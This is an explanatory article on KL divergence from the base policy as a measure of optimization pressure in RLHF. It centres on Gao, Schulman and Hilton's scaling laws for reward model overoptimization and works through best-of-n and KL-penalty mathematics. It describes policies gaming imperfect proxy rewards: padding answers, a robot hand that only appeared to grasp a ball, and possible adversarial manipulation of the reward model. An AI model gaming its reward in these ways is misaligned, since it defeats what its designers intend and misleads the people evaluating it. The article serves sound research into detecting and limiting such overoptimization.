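# KL divergence from the base policy as a measure of optimization pressure

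## Optimization measured as distance from a starting policy

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a scoring function grades them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This gradually moves the model away from its starting policy, and KL measures how far it has moved. Many researchers also use KL to measure how much optimization the model has undergone. They want such a measure because the score never quite matches what the designers intend, and its flaws matter more the harder training optimizes for it.

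In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, which are words or word fragments. The *base policy* is the model before it is optimized to raise a score, called the *proxy reward*. It has usually had some fine-tuning after its initial training on internet text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), for example, started from GPT-3 models already fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. The proxy reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements of pairs of responses to predict which response people would prefer. The *true reward* is what the designers want. Nobody can compute it directly, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in its place in their experiments.

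Answer length shows how a proxy reward can rise while the true reward falls. Suppose that longer answers are nearly always better in the comparisons used to train a reward model, so the model learns to reward length. Optimizing against it helps at first, because the policy stops giving curt replies. Then the policy starts padding its answers, and the proxy reward keeps rising as the answers get worse. Gao and colleagues use this example and report having seen it in practice, in optimized policies that wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had already measured such a bias in a reward model for summaries of Reddit posts. When a labeler improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6%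 of the time.

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording is a later paraphrase. In Goodhart's own version, given in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People who train models still use the word when they speak of optimization pressure, and if they could measure that pressure, they could ask how much of it a given reward model can withstand.

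### Definition and direction

Write π₀ for the base policy and π for the optimized one. For a given prompt, the KL of π from π₀ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible responses *y*; studies then average over prompts. In words: draw a response from the optimized policy, work out how many times likelier it is under π than under π₀, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree.

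The order of the two policies matters because KL(π‖π₀) averages over the responses of the optimized policy π, not those of the base policy π₀. Suppose π gives only the best 1% of the base policy's responses, in the same relative proportions. Each of those responses is now 100 times likelier, so KL(π‖π₀) is log 100, or about 4.6. KL(π₀‖π) is infinite, since 99% of the base policy's responses have zero probability under π. The reverse happens if π behaves almost exactly like the base policy but occasionally produces a response the base policy could not. KL(π‖π₀) is then infinite and KL(π₀‖π) is small. Real language models give every token some probability, so neither value is infinite, but the asymmetry remains.

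KL(optimized‖base) stays modest when a policy narrows to part of what the base policy already does, and grows large when it shifts to responses the base policy would rarely produce. This makes it useful for detecting when a policy may be over-optimizing a proxy reward, because a reward model has usually learned from responses written by the base policy or something close to it, and its scores are least trustworthy on unfamiliar kinds of text. Lambert, in *Regularization*, calls this order the reverse KL and warns that the common phrase "KL distance" is colloquial, since KL is not a true distance. Lambert also reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) measured the opposite order, KL(initial‖trained), and found that it predicts how much the model forgets of earlier tasks, with an R² of 0.96.

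A response is a sequence of tokens, and KL splits along the sequence. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the log ratio for the whole response is the sum of the log ratios at each position. Averaging over responses from π then gives the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

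Each term on the right compares the two policies' predictions for the next token, given the tokens the optimized policy has already written. A 500-token response with a KL of 10 averages 0.02 per token. Training code also handles the KL token by token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reward as arriving once, at the end of the response, while the KL term is spread over the tokens as differences of log-probabilities.

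Total and per-token KL can give very different impressions of the same model, so either figure has to be reported with the response length. A per-token average can also hide where the change occurs. Suppose a policy always opens with a token to which the base policy assigns a probability of 1 in 22,000, then continues exactly as the base policy would. In a 500-token response, the first token contributes about 10 nats and the other 499 contribute none, so the average is only 0.02 nats per token.

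### What a nat buys

KL computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. To get a sense of scale, suppose we rank the base policy's responses to a prompt by proxy reward and keep only the top fraction *q*. Each remaining response becomes 1/*q* times as likely, so the log ratio is log(1/*q*) for all of them, and so is the KL. This is the lowest KL possible for a policy whose responses always fall in that top fraction. Keeping the best 37% therefore corresponds to 1 nat, the best tenth to 2.3 nats, the best hundredth to 4.6 nats, and the best 1 in 22,000 to 10 nats. Each further halving of the fraction kept adds 0.69 nats, however small the fraction already is.

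*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) measures optimization pressure in the same way, but over candidate models instead of responses. It conditions on a proxy score in the top fraction α, and strong pressure means that α goes to zero.

Selection is all or nothing, and much of what one worries about in a model is neither. Consider an event that the base policy produces once in a million responses, such as a reply that gives away a password. To make the event certain costs log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. To raise its probability only to some value *a*, from a base probability *p*, costs at least

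$$a\log\frac{a}{p}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-p},$$

and a policy reaches this minimum by leaving the relative probabilities of everything else alone. With *p* at one in a million, the formula gives:

| Probability of the event under the optimized policy | KL from the base policy, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 6.2 |
| 100% | 13.8 |

In the second row, the event has become ten thousand times more likely, but the KL divergence from the base policy is less than a tenth of a nat. The log ratio for the event is 9.2, but it is weighted by the event's 1% probability under the optimized policy, so it contributes only 0.092. The other 99% of responses have each become slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.01. Over a thousand conversations, the base policy would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the event at all, while the optimized policy would produce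 it about ten times.

A KL cap of 5 nats does prevent this event from becoming likelier than about 41%. But the cap cannot keep a rare event rare, which would be a more useful guarantee for a single leaked password. Gao and colleagues concede the general point when they write that "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could substantially change behaviour within a small KL budget. They also note that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises its KL without raising either the proxy or the true reward.

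### The best policy for a given KL

Selection also does not achieve the highest proxy reward for a given KL. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that with no limit on KL, a policy that maximizes only expected reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. This happens even when the reward is perfect, so they treat the collapse as a separate problem from a misspecified reward. If that response is 500 tokens long and the base policy gives each token a probability of one third, the collapsed policy's KL from the base policy is about 550 nats.

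The usual remedy is a KL penalty. Training maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where *r* is the proxy reward and β sets how much reward justifies a given departure from the base policy. The optimum has a closed form. Define a new policy by multiplying each base probability by the exponential of its scaled reward, and dividing by a constant *Z* so that the probabilities add up to one:

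$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives *r*(*y*) = β[log π_β(*y*) − log π₀(*y*) + log *Z*]. Put this into *J*. The terms in log π₀ cancel, and what remains is

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole agent trajectories. Changing the base policy into π_β is called exponential tilting, and it shifts probability toward high-reward responses. If β is 0.5 and one response scores one point higher than another, tilting multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by *e*², or about 7.4. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base policy as the prior, the exponentiated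 reward as the evidence and the tilted policy as the posterior.

A designer could instead fix a budget *K* on the KL and maximize proxy reward under it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sets up the problem this way and says that *K* constrains optimization pressure. Penalty and budget lead to the same policies. The tilted policy π_β maximizes reward minus β times KL, so no policy with the same KL or less can have more reward. π_β is therefore also the best policy for a budget equal to its own KL. As β falls from very large values towards zero, the KL of π_β rises from zero to its value when the policy collapses onto the highest-reward responses, and every budget in between has a matching β. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) multiplies the reward by λ instead of multiplying the KL by β, so a larger λ corresponds to a smaller β. It interprets λ as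 optimization pressure, though its distribution is over policies, not responses.

At the tilted optimum, the coefficient β is also the rate at which expected proxy reward rises per additional nat, because the penalized objective is maximized where the marginal gain equals the penalty. As the budget grows, β falls, so each additional nat adds less reward. When proxy scores under the base policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a budget of *K* nats raises expected proxy reward by σ√(2*K*). Two nats therefore raise the average score by two standard deviations, and eight nats raise it by four. Keeping only the top 1% of responses uses 4.6 nats and raises the average by 2.67 standard deviations, while tilting with the same budget raises it by 3.03. For other well-behaved distributions, the square root is a good approximation when the budget is small. These results describe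 only the proxy reward and don't determine whether the true reward also rises.

### From stabilizer to gauge

KL control began as a branch of control theory, in work by Todorov in 2007 and by Kappen and Rawlik in 2012, on agents that maximize a reward while deviating as little as possible from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a recurrent network on melodies, froze a copy as the prior, and used reinforcement learning to train another copy to follow rules of music theory, with a KL term keeping it close to the frozen one. They included the KL term because a hand-written reward is seldom complete, and whatever the rules leave out should come from the data. Listeners rated the new melodies as significantly more pleasing than those of the original network.

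In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chat models on recorded conversations, with rewards based on signs such as the user's sentiment and the length of the chat. They split the KL penalty into two terms. The log-probability under the prior rewards the model for plausible words of the kind the recorded data covers. The negative log-probability under the model itself is an entropy bonus, which rewards variety and keeps the model from repeating a few stock phrases.

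The version of the KL penalty that later language model training adopted comes from OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model against a reward model trained on human comparisons, and subtracted β log(π/π₀) from the reward. They argued that this term acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their stylistic tasks, they also relied on it to keep continuations coherent and on topic, because labelers judged only style, such as whether a continuation was cheerful.

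In theory, a value of β fixes a value of KL. But Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and used a controller that raised β when the KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text, on continuations of only 24 tokens, so the cheerful model had about 0.4 nats per token. They also plotted reward against KL. For a smaller model and an artificial reward, they estimated the best attainable curve by reweighting base-policy samples with the tilting formula. Their trained policies were well short of this curve after two million training episodes and much closer after more.

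Stiennon and colleagues kept the penalty and its justifications for their Reddit summaries, and also used it to study how far one can optimize a reward model before its evaluations become useless. They trained a series of policies against one reward model with different values of β and had people compare the summaries with human-written ones. As the degree of optimization increased, the preference scores first rose and then fell. The paper calls one heavily optimized policy the KL 250 model. On summaries that were supposed to stay under 48 tokens, 250 nats is more than 5 per token, so a typical token was over a hundred times likelier under this policy than under the base policy.

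For a time, researchers chose the strength of the penalty by judgment and trial and error. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) set β ad hoc, "to target a KL range we deemed reasonable", mostly at 0.02. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, tested a range of coefficients and found that 0 and 2 both gave poor results by human ratings, while the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Some practitioners came to think the penalty was unnecessary. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the KL reaches a threshold.

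*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) strengthened the case for using KL as a measure of optimization pressure. It found that the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL during training. It offers an explanation based on a series expansion, in which a small policy change moves reward in proportion to the change and KL in proportion to its square. The paper also suggests, while noting that the idea may be ill-defined, that the linear stretch marks the phase in which training only concentrates the model on behaviour it already had, rather than teaching it something new. Korbak and colleagues listed the square-root relation among the findings that their Bayesian account did not yet explain.

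Gao and colleagues built on that relation by plotting reward against *d*, the square root of KL, and described KL distance as "a resource to be spent". In nearly all of their reinforcement-learning runs the penalty coefficient was zero, so no term in the reward held the policy near its starting point, but they still used the KL from the base policy to measure how far each run had gone. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, does contain an implicit KL penalty that ties the policy to a recent version of itself. This limits how fast the policy changes and so indirectly makes the KL from the base policy grow much more slowly. According to Lambert, a KL penalty against a reference model is still the most popular way to restrain this kind of training as of 2026. Lambert also describes researchers who follow the KL closely from run to run, partly because a very large value can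 mean a bug or a broken model.

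## The 2022 OpenAI scaling laws: true reward plotted against KL

Stiennon and colleagues saw human preference rise and then fall as their policies moved away from the base policy, but they studied only one reward model. Predicting where the fall begins takes many more measurements, and each is expensive because neighbouring policies differ only slightly and telling them apart takes many human comparisons. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this expense by running their experiment without human judges.

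### A reward model in place of human judges

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the gold reward model, in place of people. For each prompt, the policy wrote two responses, and the one with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred. (The researchers also tried drawing the winner at random, but the results were noisier.) They set aside 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Two even smaller proxies did little better than chance and didn't fit the trend, so the researchers excluded them.

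The proxy learns from the gold model's choices between responses, as an ordinary reward model learns from people's choices. But the experimenters can easily use the gold model to compute the true reward of any response, including the strange ones that appear late in optimization.

The policies had 1.2 or 6 billion parameters and answered a broad mix of written instructions. Gao and colleagues optimized them against the proxies in two ways. Reinforcement learning, by proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights in small steps. Best-of-*n* sampling leaves the weights alone: it draws *n* responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL depends only on *n*:

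$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Restricting the base policy to its top 1/*n* of responses gives a KL of log *n* nats. Best-of-*n* is less strict, since the response it selects often falls outside that fraction, and for large *n* its KL is nearly 1 nat lower. Its KL is 5.9 nats at *n* = 1,000 and 10.0 nats at *n* = 60,000.

After the experiments, the researchers shifted each reward model's scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the base policy's average.

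### Two curves and their peaks

Under both methods the gold reward climbs, levels off and falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues found a two-parameter formula for each, with *d* for the square root of KL:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The values of α and β differ between the methods and between reward models. In both formulas, the bracket is the average gold reward gained per unit of distance. It falls linearly as *d* grows for best-of-*n* and logarithmically for reinforcement learning, where each doubling of *d* lowers it by about 0.69β.

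Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope of the best-of-*n* curve is α − 2β*d*, so it peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The slope of the RL curve is α − β − β log *d*, so it peaks when log *d* = α/β − 1. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | *d*(α − β*d*) | *d*(α − β log *d*) |
| Distance *d* at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
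| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is where the maximum occurs, not how high it is.)

Invented coefficients show how the formulas behave. With α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*n*, the gold reward peaks at one standard deviation above the base policy when *d* = 2 (4 nats), which takes an *n* of about 150. It falls back to the base policy's level at *d* = 4 (16 nats), which would take about 24 million samples per prompt. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for RL, the gold reward peaks at 0.9 when *d* ≈ 4.5 (20 nats) and falls back to the base policy's level at about 148 nats.

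The exponential makes the RL peak very sensitive to β. If a better reward model lowers β from 0.2 to 0.15, the peak moves from 20 nats to 106. The same proportional cut in the best-of-*n* example moves the peak only from 4 nats to about 7. Using the RL law to decide when to stop training therefore requires a precise estimate of β, because a small error can shift the predicted stopping point several-fold.

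### How well the formulas predict

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats. They report that the formula predicted the new results accurately, and they fairly call this a true advance prediction. However, using sixty times as many samples extended the data only from *d* = 2.4 to *d* = 3.2 on the axis the formula uses, about 30% further.

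The RL formula had no comparable test, because Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing the whole data set. They then fitted its coefficients to the low-KL part and checked how well the curve matched the rest.

The logarithmic formula also cannot be right close to the base policy, because its slope grows without limit as *d* approaches zero. If the base policy's gold scores are roughly normal with a variance of 1, no policy can gain more than √2, about 1.41, per unit of *d*, even if it is optimized directly against the gold model. Gao and colleagues noted the infinite slope and tried replacing log *d* with log(1 + *d*), which made the slope finite but extrapolated much worse. They also tried a power law, *d*(α − β*d*^γ), which needs a third parameter. The best fits had a small γ, where the power law is almost indistinguishable from the logarithm. With γ equal to 1, the power law is the best-of-*n*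 formula, so the two published laws are closely related and differ in how quickly the gain from further distance shrinks.

Proxy scores were harder to fit than gold scores. They grew roughly in proportion to *d* at large KL, but a straight line did not fit best-of-*n* well, and extrapolated fits underestimated them for both methods. This is inconvenient in practice because a developer training on real human feedback can always monitor the proxy score but can rarely measure the true one.

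### Reward-model size, data and policy size

The most useful result for prediction is how the coefficients change with the size of the reward model. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 comparisons, both coefficients of the best-of-*n* law changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For RL, a single α fitted every size, and β fell as the reward model grew. Larger reward models therefore let the policy move further from the base policy before the true reward began to fall. In *Lecture 9* of a 2026 course, Lambert points out that under RL the curve turns over much more sharply for small reward models.

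Because α is shared, the formula gives every reward model the same gold reward, α, at *d* = 1, where log *d* is zero. Below that distance, log *d* is negative and a larger β raises the result, so the formula ranks the smallest reward models highest for any KL under 1 nat. This ranking is not credible, and it is another sign that the formula fails near the origin.

Gao and colleagues then varied the amount of training data for a 12-million-parameter proxy. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but the coefficients followed no clean trend. Below a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance, and optimizing against them gained little. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* later gave an explicit law in dataset size.

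"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tests whether reward models trained on small data sets did poorly because they had too few training steps. A reward model that guesses has a loss of 0.693 on these comparisons. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the validation loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 brought it to 0.684, with no change in the gold score after optimization. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons took the same number of steps as the four passes but reached 0.655, with a substantially better gold score. The improvement came from the additional distinct comparisons rather than the additional steps. Larger reward models did not cross the threshold with noticeably less data than smaller ones, though the paper notes that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be peculiar to its setup.

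They also suspected that two reward models with equal validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of model size and amount of training data. Their results support this only weakly. If this is true, a developer could estimate a reward model's robustness from its validation loss before training a policy.

Policy size mattered much less than Gao and colleagues expected. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters using the same 12-million-parameter proxy, and again using a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and had less to gain. They saw no sign that it found flaws in the proxy sooner, as a stronger model might. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy had a lower KL after the same number of training steps.

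They offer one possible explanation, based on Korbak and colleagues' account of the base policy as a Bayesian prior. A larger policy may be a better model of the human demonstrations, and so a better prior, without putting more pressure on the reward model. The comparison covers only two policies, less than a factor of ten apart in size, so it is limited evidence about much more capable systems.

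### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of an explicit KL penalty by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several penalty coefficients, and plotting gold reward against KL for each. The curves overlapped. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, but an unpenalized run had the same gold reward when it reached that KL. On this evidence, a developer could get the same true reward by training without a penalty and stopping early.

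At a given KL, runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one. This is expected, because the optimum of the penalized objective has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL. Their gold reward was not measurably higher, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider. This is why the authors set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

A reader of Gao and colleagues' online summary of the paper was surprised that penalized and early-stopped runs reached the same gold reward at the same KL. Since their proxy scores differed, the runs must have produced different policies that the gold model happened to rate equally. The reader also argued that the equivalence should fail for a large proxy trained on plenty of data, because such a proxy is nearly a copy of the gold model, so more proxy reward per nat would mean more gold reward per nat. Gao and colleagues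 had no firm answer, but guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL and that the extra steps "do something weird". They also said they were less confident in the equivalence than in their other results, because they had seen it disappear with other hyperparameters, though they had also seen it recur in other environments.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the setup with openly available models. With a single reward model, they needed a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which lowered the gold reward considerably. They also trained five reward models from different random seeds and optimized either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With these ensembles, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of gold reward.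 A weak KL penalty can therefore be useful when something else limits the errors in the reward.

### What α and β might stand for

Gao and colleagues tried to explain the two coefficients with a classification of Goodhart effects that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2018. *Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score X̂ equals the true reward *X* plus independent noise *Z*. A response with a high proxy score probably has a high true reward, and probably also has lucky noise. If both *X* and *Z* are normally distributed, then

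$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, three quarters of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward and the rest is noise, however high the proxy goes. With noise of this kind, the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls, and the same is approximately true when the noise is small and bounded. The gold reward does fall in the experiments, so either something else is also happening or the noise has a different distribution.

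The paper's main candidate explanation is *extremal* Goodhart, in which the relation between proxy and true reward weakens or reverses on responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. One example is a policy that pads its answers because its reward model scores longer ones higher.

The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to *d*, so they attribute the gap between its slope and α to regressional Goodhart, a constant loss of true reward per unit of distance. They attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, because that term produces the downturn. On this reading, the smaller β of larger reward models means that they remain more accurate on unfamiliar text.

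The match is suggestive, but one reader of the summary objected that there was no reason for Goodhart effects to separate so neatly. Gao and colleagues replied that some regressional effects can be separated cleanly but agreed that "the rest is a bit blurry."

The RL formula has a more specific problem. Its α is the gold reward at *d* = 1, not the slope at the starting point, which is infinite. Where *d* = 1 falls depends on the unit of KL. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats makes every *d* about 1.2 times as large, which adds 0.18 to log *d*. Keeping the same curve then requires adding 0.18β to α, apart from an overall rescaling. A change of unit therefore moves some of the supposed extremal effect into the regressional term. The best-of-*n* law does not have this problem, since a change of unit only rescales its coefficients. In the version published at ICML in 2023, Gao and colleagues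 kept the regressional reading of α and left out the discussion of extremal Goodhart.

### Fresh feedback in several rounds

Partway through RL, developers can also collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used the RL law to estimate how much this helps, assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round and that distances add up. The second assumption fits their runs without a penalty, where KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

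Suppose a policy covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds. Each round covers *d*/*k* and gains (*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*)). Adding up the *k* rounds gives

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

Running *k* rounds gains β*d* log *k* over a single round covering the same distance, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. With the earlier invented coefficients (α = 0.5, β = 0.2), a single round peaks at 0.9 when *d* ≈ 4.5, and four rounds over that distance reach about 2.1. The gain depends on β but not α, so by the authors' reading fresh feedback counteracts the failures on unfamiliar text but does nothing about noise.

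The formula cannot hold for large *k*, because it implies that a policy can reach any gold reward at any distance if the rounds are short enough. This again comes from the infinite slope at the origin, since each short round starts on the part of the curve that is too steep. Gao and colleagues expect the law to break down below some minimum distance per round and leave finding that minimum to others.

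Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy, and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy.

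Repeated rounds of feedback reduced overoptimization. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed after the KL passed about 200 nats, falling below zero, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high KL. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization persisted in the fourth regardless of the experimenters' choices.

Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they restarted from the base policy each round and trained the new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far. They got the worst results when they continued from the previous round's policy, which is the setup that Gao and colleagues' formula describes. Those policies overoptimized early and did not recover, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of entropy, meaning that after so much training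 the policy's responses had too little variety left to optimize.

The experiment does not cleanly test the log *k* term. It violates the assumption that the coefficients stay constant, because the proxies grew more accurate as data accumulated. The formula also describes short rounds in which the policy gets fresh feedback before it overoptimizes, whereas each round in the experiment ran for 6,000 PPO steps, long enough for an early round to pass its peak. In practice, the experiment shows only that new feedback does not easily rescue a policy that has already overoptimized.

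### Replications and limits

Other groups have reproduced the rise and fall of the true reward. Coste and colleagues did so qualitatively with Pythia models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate the rate at which human labelers disagree. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same arch-shaped curve under PPO with OPT models and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. The KL values in these studies are not always comparable with those of Gao and colleagues. For PPO, Coste and colleagues averaged half the square of the log ratio instead of the log ratio itself, because the plain average is noisy and can come out negative in a sample. The two estimates agree when the policies are close together, but 150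 on their axis need not mean 150 nats.

*RePO* (2025) reports that the RL formula also fits accurately with something other than KL on the horizontal axis. The paper's method trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It replaces *d* with the average margin by which the policy favours the preferred response over the rejected one, and the gold score with win rates judged by GPT-4. A formula with two free coefficients can follow many curves that rise and then fall, so a good fit to such a curve is not strong evidence that KL is the right variable for the axis.

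All the fitted curves in the 2022 paper come from a single environment, the InstructGPT instructions, with mostly default PPO settings. Gao and colleagues mention visually similar results on WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project in which a model answers questions using a web browser. They warn that trends might differ in other settings.

The smooth curves are also averages over many prompts. On a single prompt, the gold score can rise and fall sharply as *n* increases. In one example with a 12-million-parameter proxy, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which had a far higher proxy score than the sponge but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than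 that of the correct answer.

The main limitation is that the experiment measures the gap between a proxy and its gold model, not the gap between the labels and what people want. People can reward something that only looks right, as when a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Gao and colleagues say the second gap plausibly contains most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective. In the ICML version they add that the synthetic method can therefore give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. This affects the trend with reward-model size, because the largest proxy had the same architecture as the gold model and half as many parameters, so some of its apparent robustness may come from resembling the gold model. The 2026 study of dataset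 size used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of at most 4 billion parameters, a much larger difference in size.

Anthropic used a different design that needs no synthetic ground truth. According to Lambert, its researchers split their human preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter model on each half, optimized a policy against one model and scored it with both. A gap between the two scores shows that the policy has exploited quirks of the model it was optimized against. The comparison misses flaws that both models learned from the same kind of labelers. Gao and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own setup, since reward models may make correlated mistakes.

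Gao et al. did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy, because their models were not capable enough. They warn that the scaling laws may break down once models are capable of it.

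## Best-of-n sampling versus reinforcement learning: equal KL, unequal optimization

Gao and colleagues fitted separate formulas to best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning, both as functions of KL from the base policy. The two methods use KL very differently, so five nats can put different amounts of optimization pressure on a reward model depending on the method. Best-of-*n* is easier to analyse because its KL can be derived exactly.

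### The KL of the best of n draws

Best-of-*n* uses only the ranking of responses by proxy score. Give each response a percentile *u* between 0 and 1, the fraction of base-policy responses that score below it. A single draw from the base policy is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, so its probability density is 1 throughout. The best of *n* draws lands below *u* only if all *n* draws do, which has probability *u* to the power *n*. Differentiating gives the density of the winner, and the KL is the average logarithm of that density:

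$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step holds because log *u* averages −1/*n* for the winner. At *n* = 1,000, where the KL is 5.9 nats, the best possible response becomes 1,000 times likelier than under the base policy, and every response below about the 99.3rd percentile becomes less likely.

The derivation assumes that no two draws are the same response. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound on the KL, although many papers had used it as an equality. A response with base probability *p* covers an interval of percentiles of width *p*. Its probability ratio is the average density over that interval, and averaging before taking the logarithm lowers the KL.

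Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As *n* grows, best-of-*n* returns the better output almost every time, and the KL approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula instead gives 5.9 nats at *n* = 1,000, and its value keeps growing with *n*. In general, the KL cannot exceed log(1/ε), where ε is the base policy's probability of the top-scoring response, because best-of-*n* can at most return that response every time.

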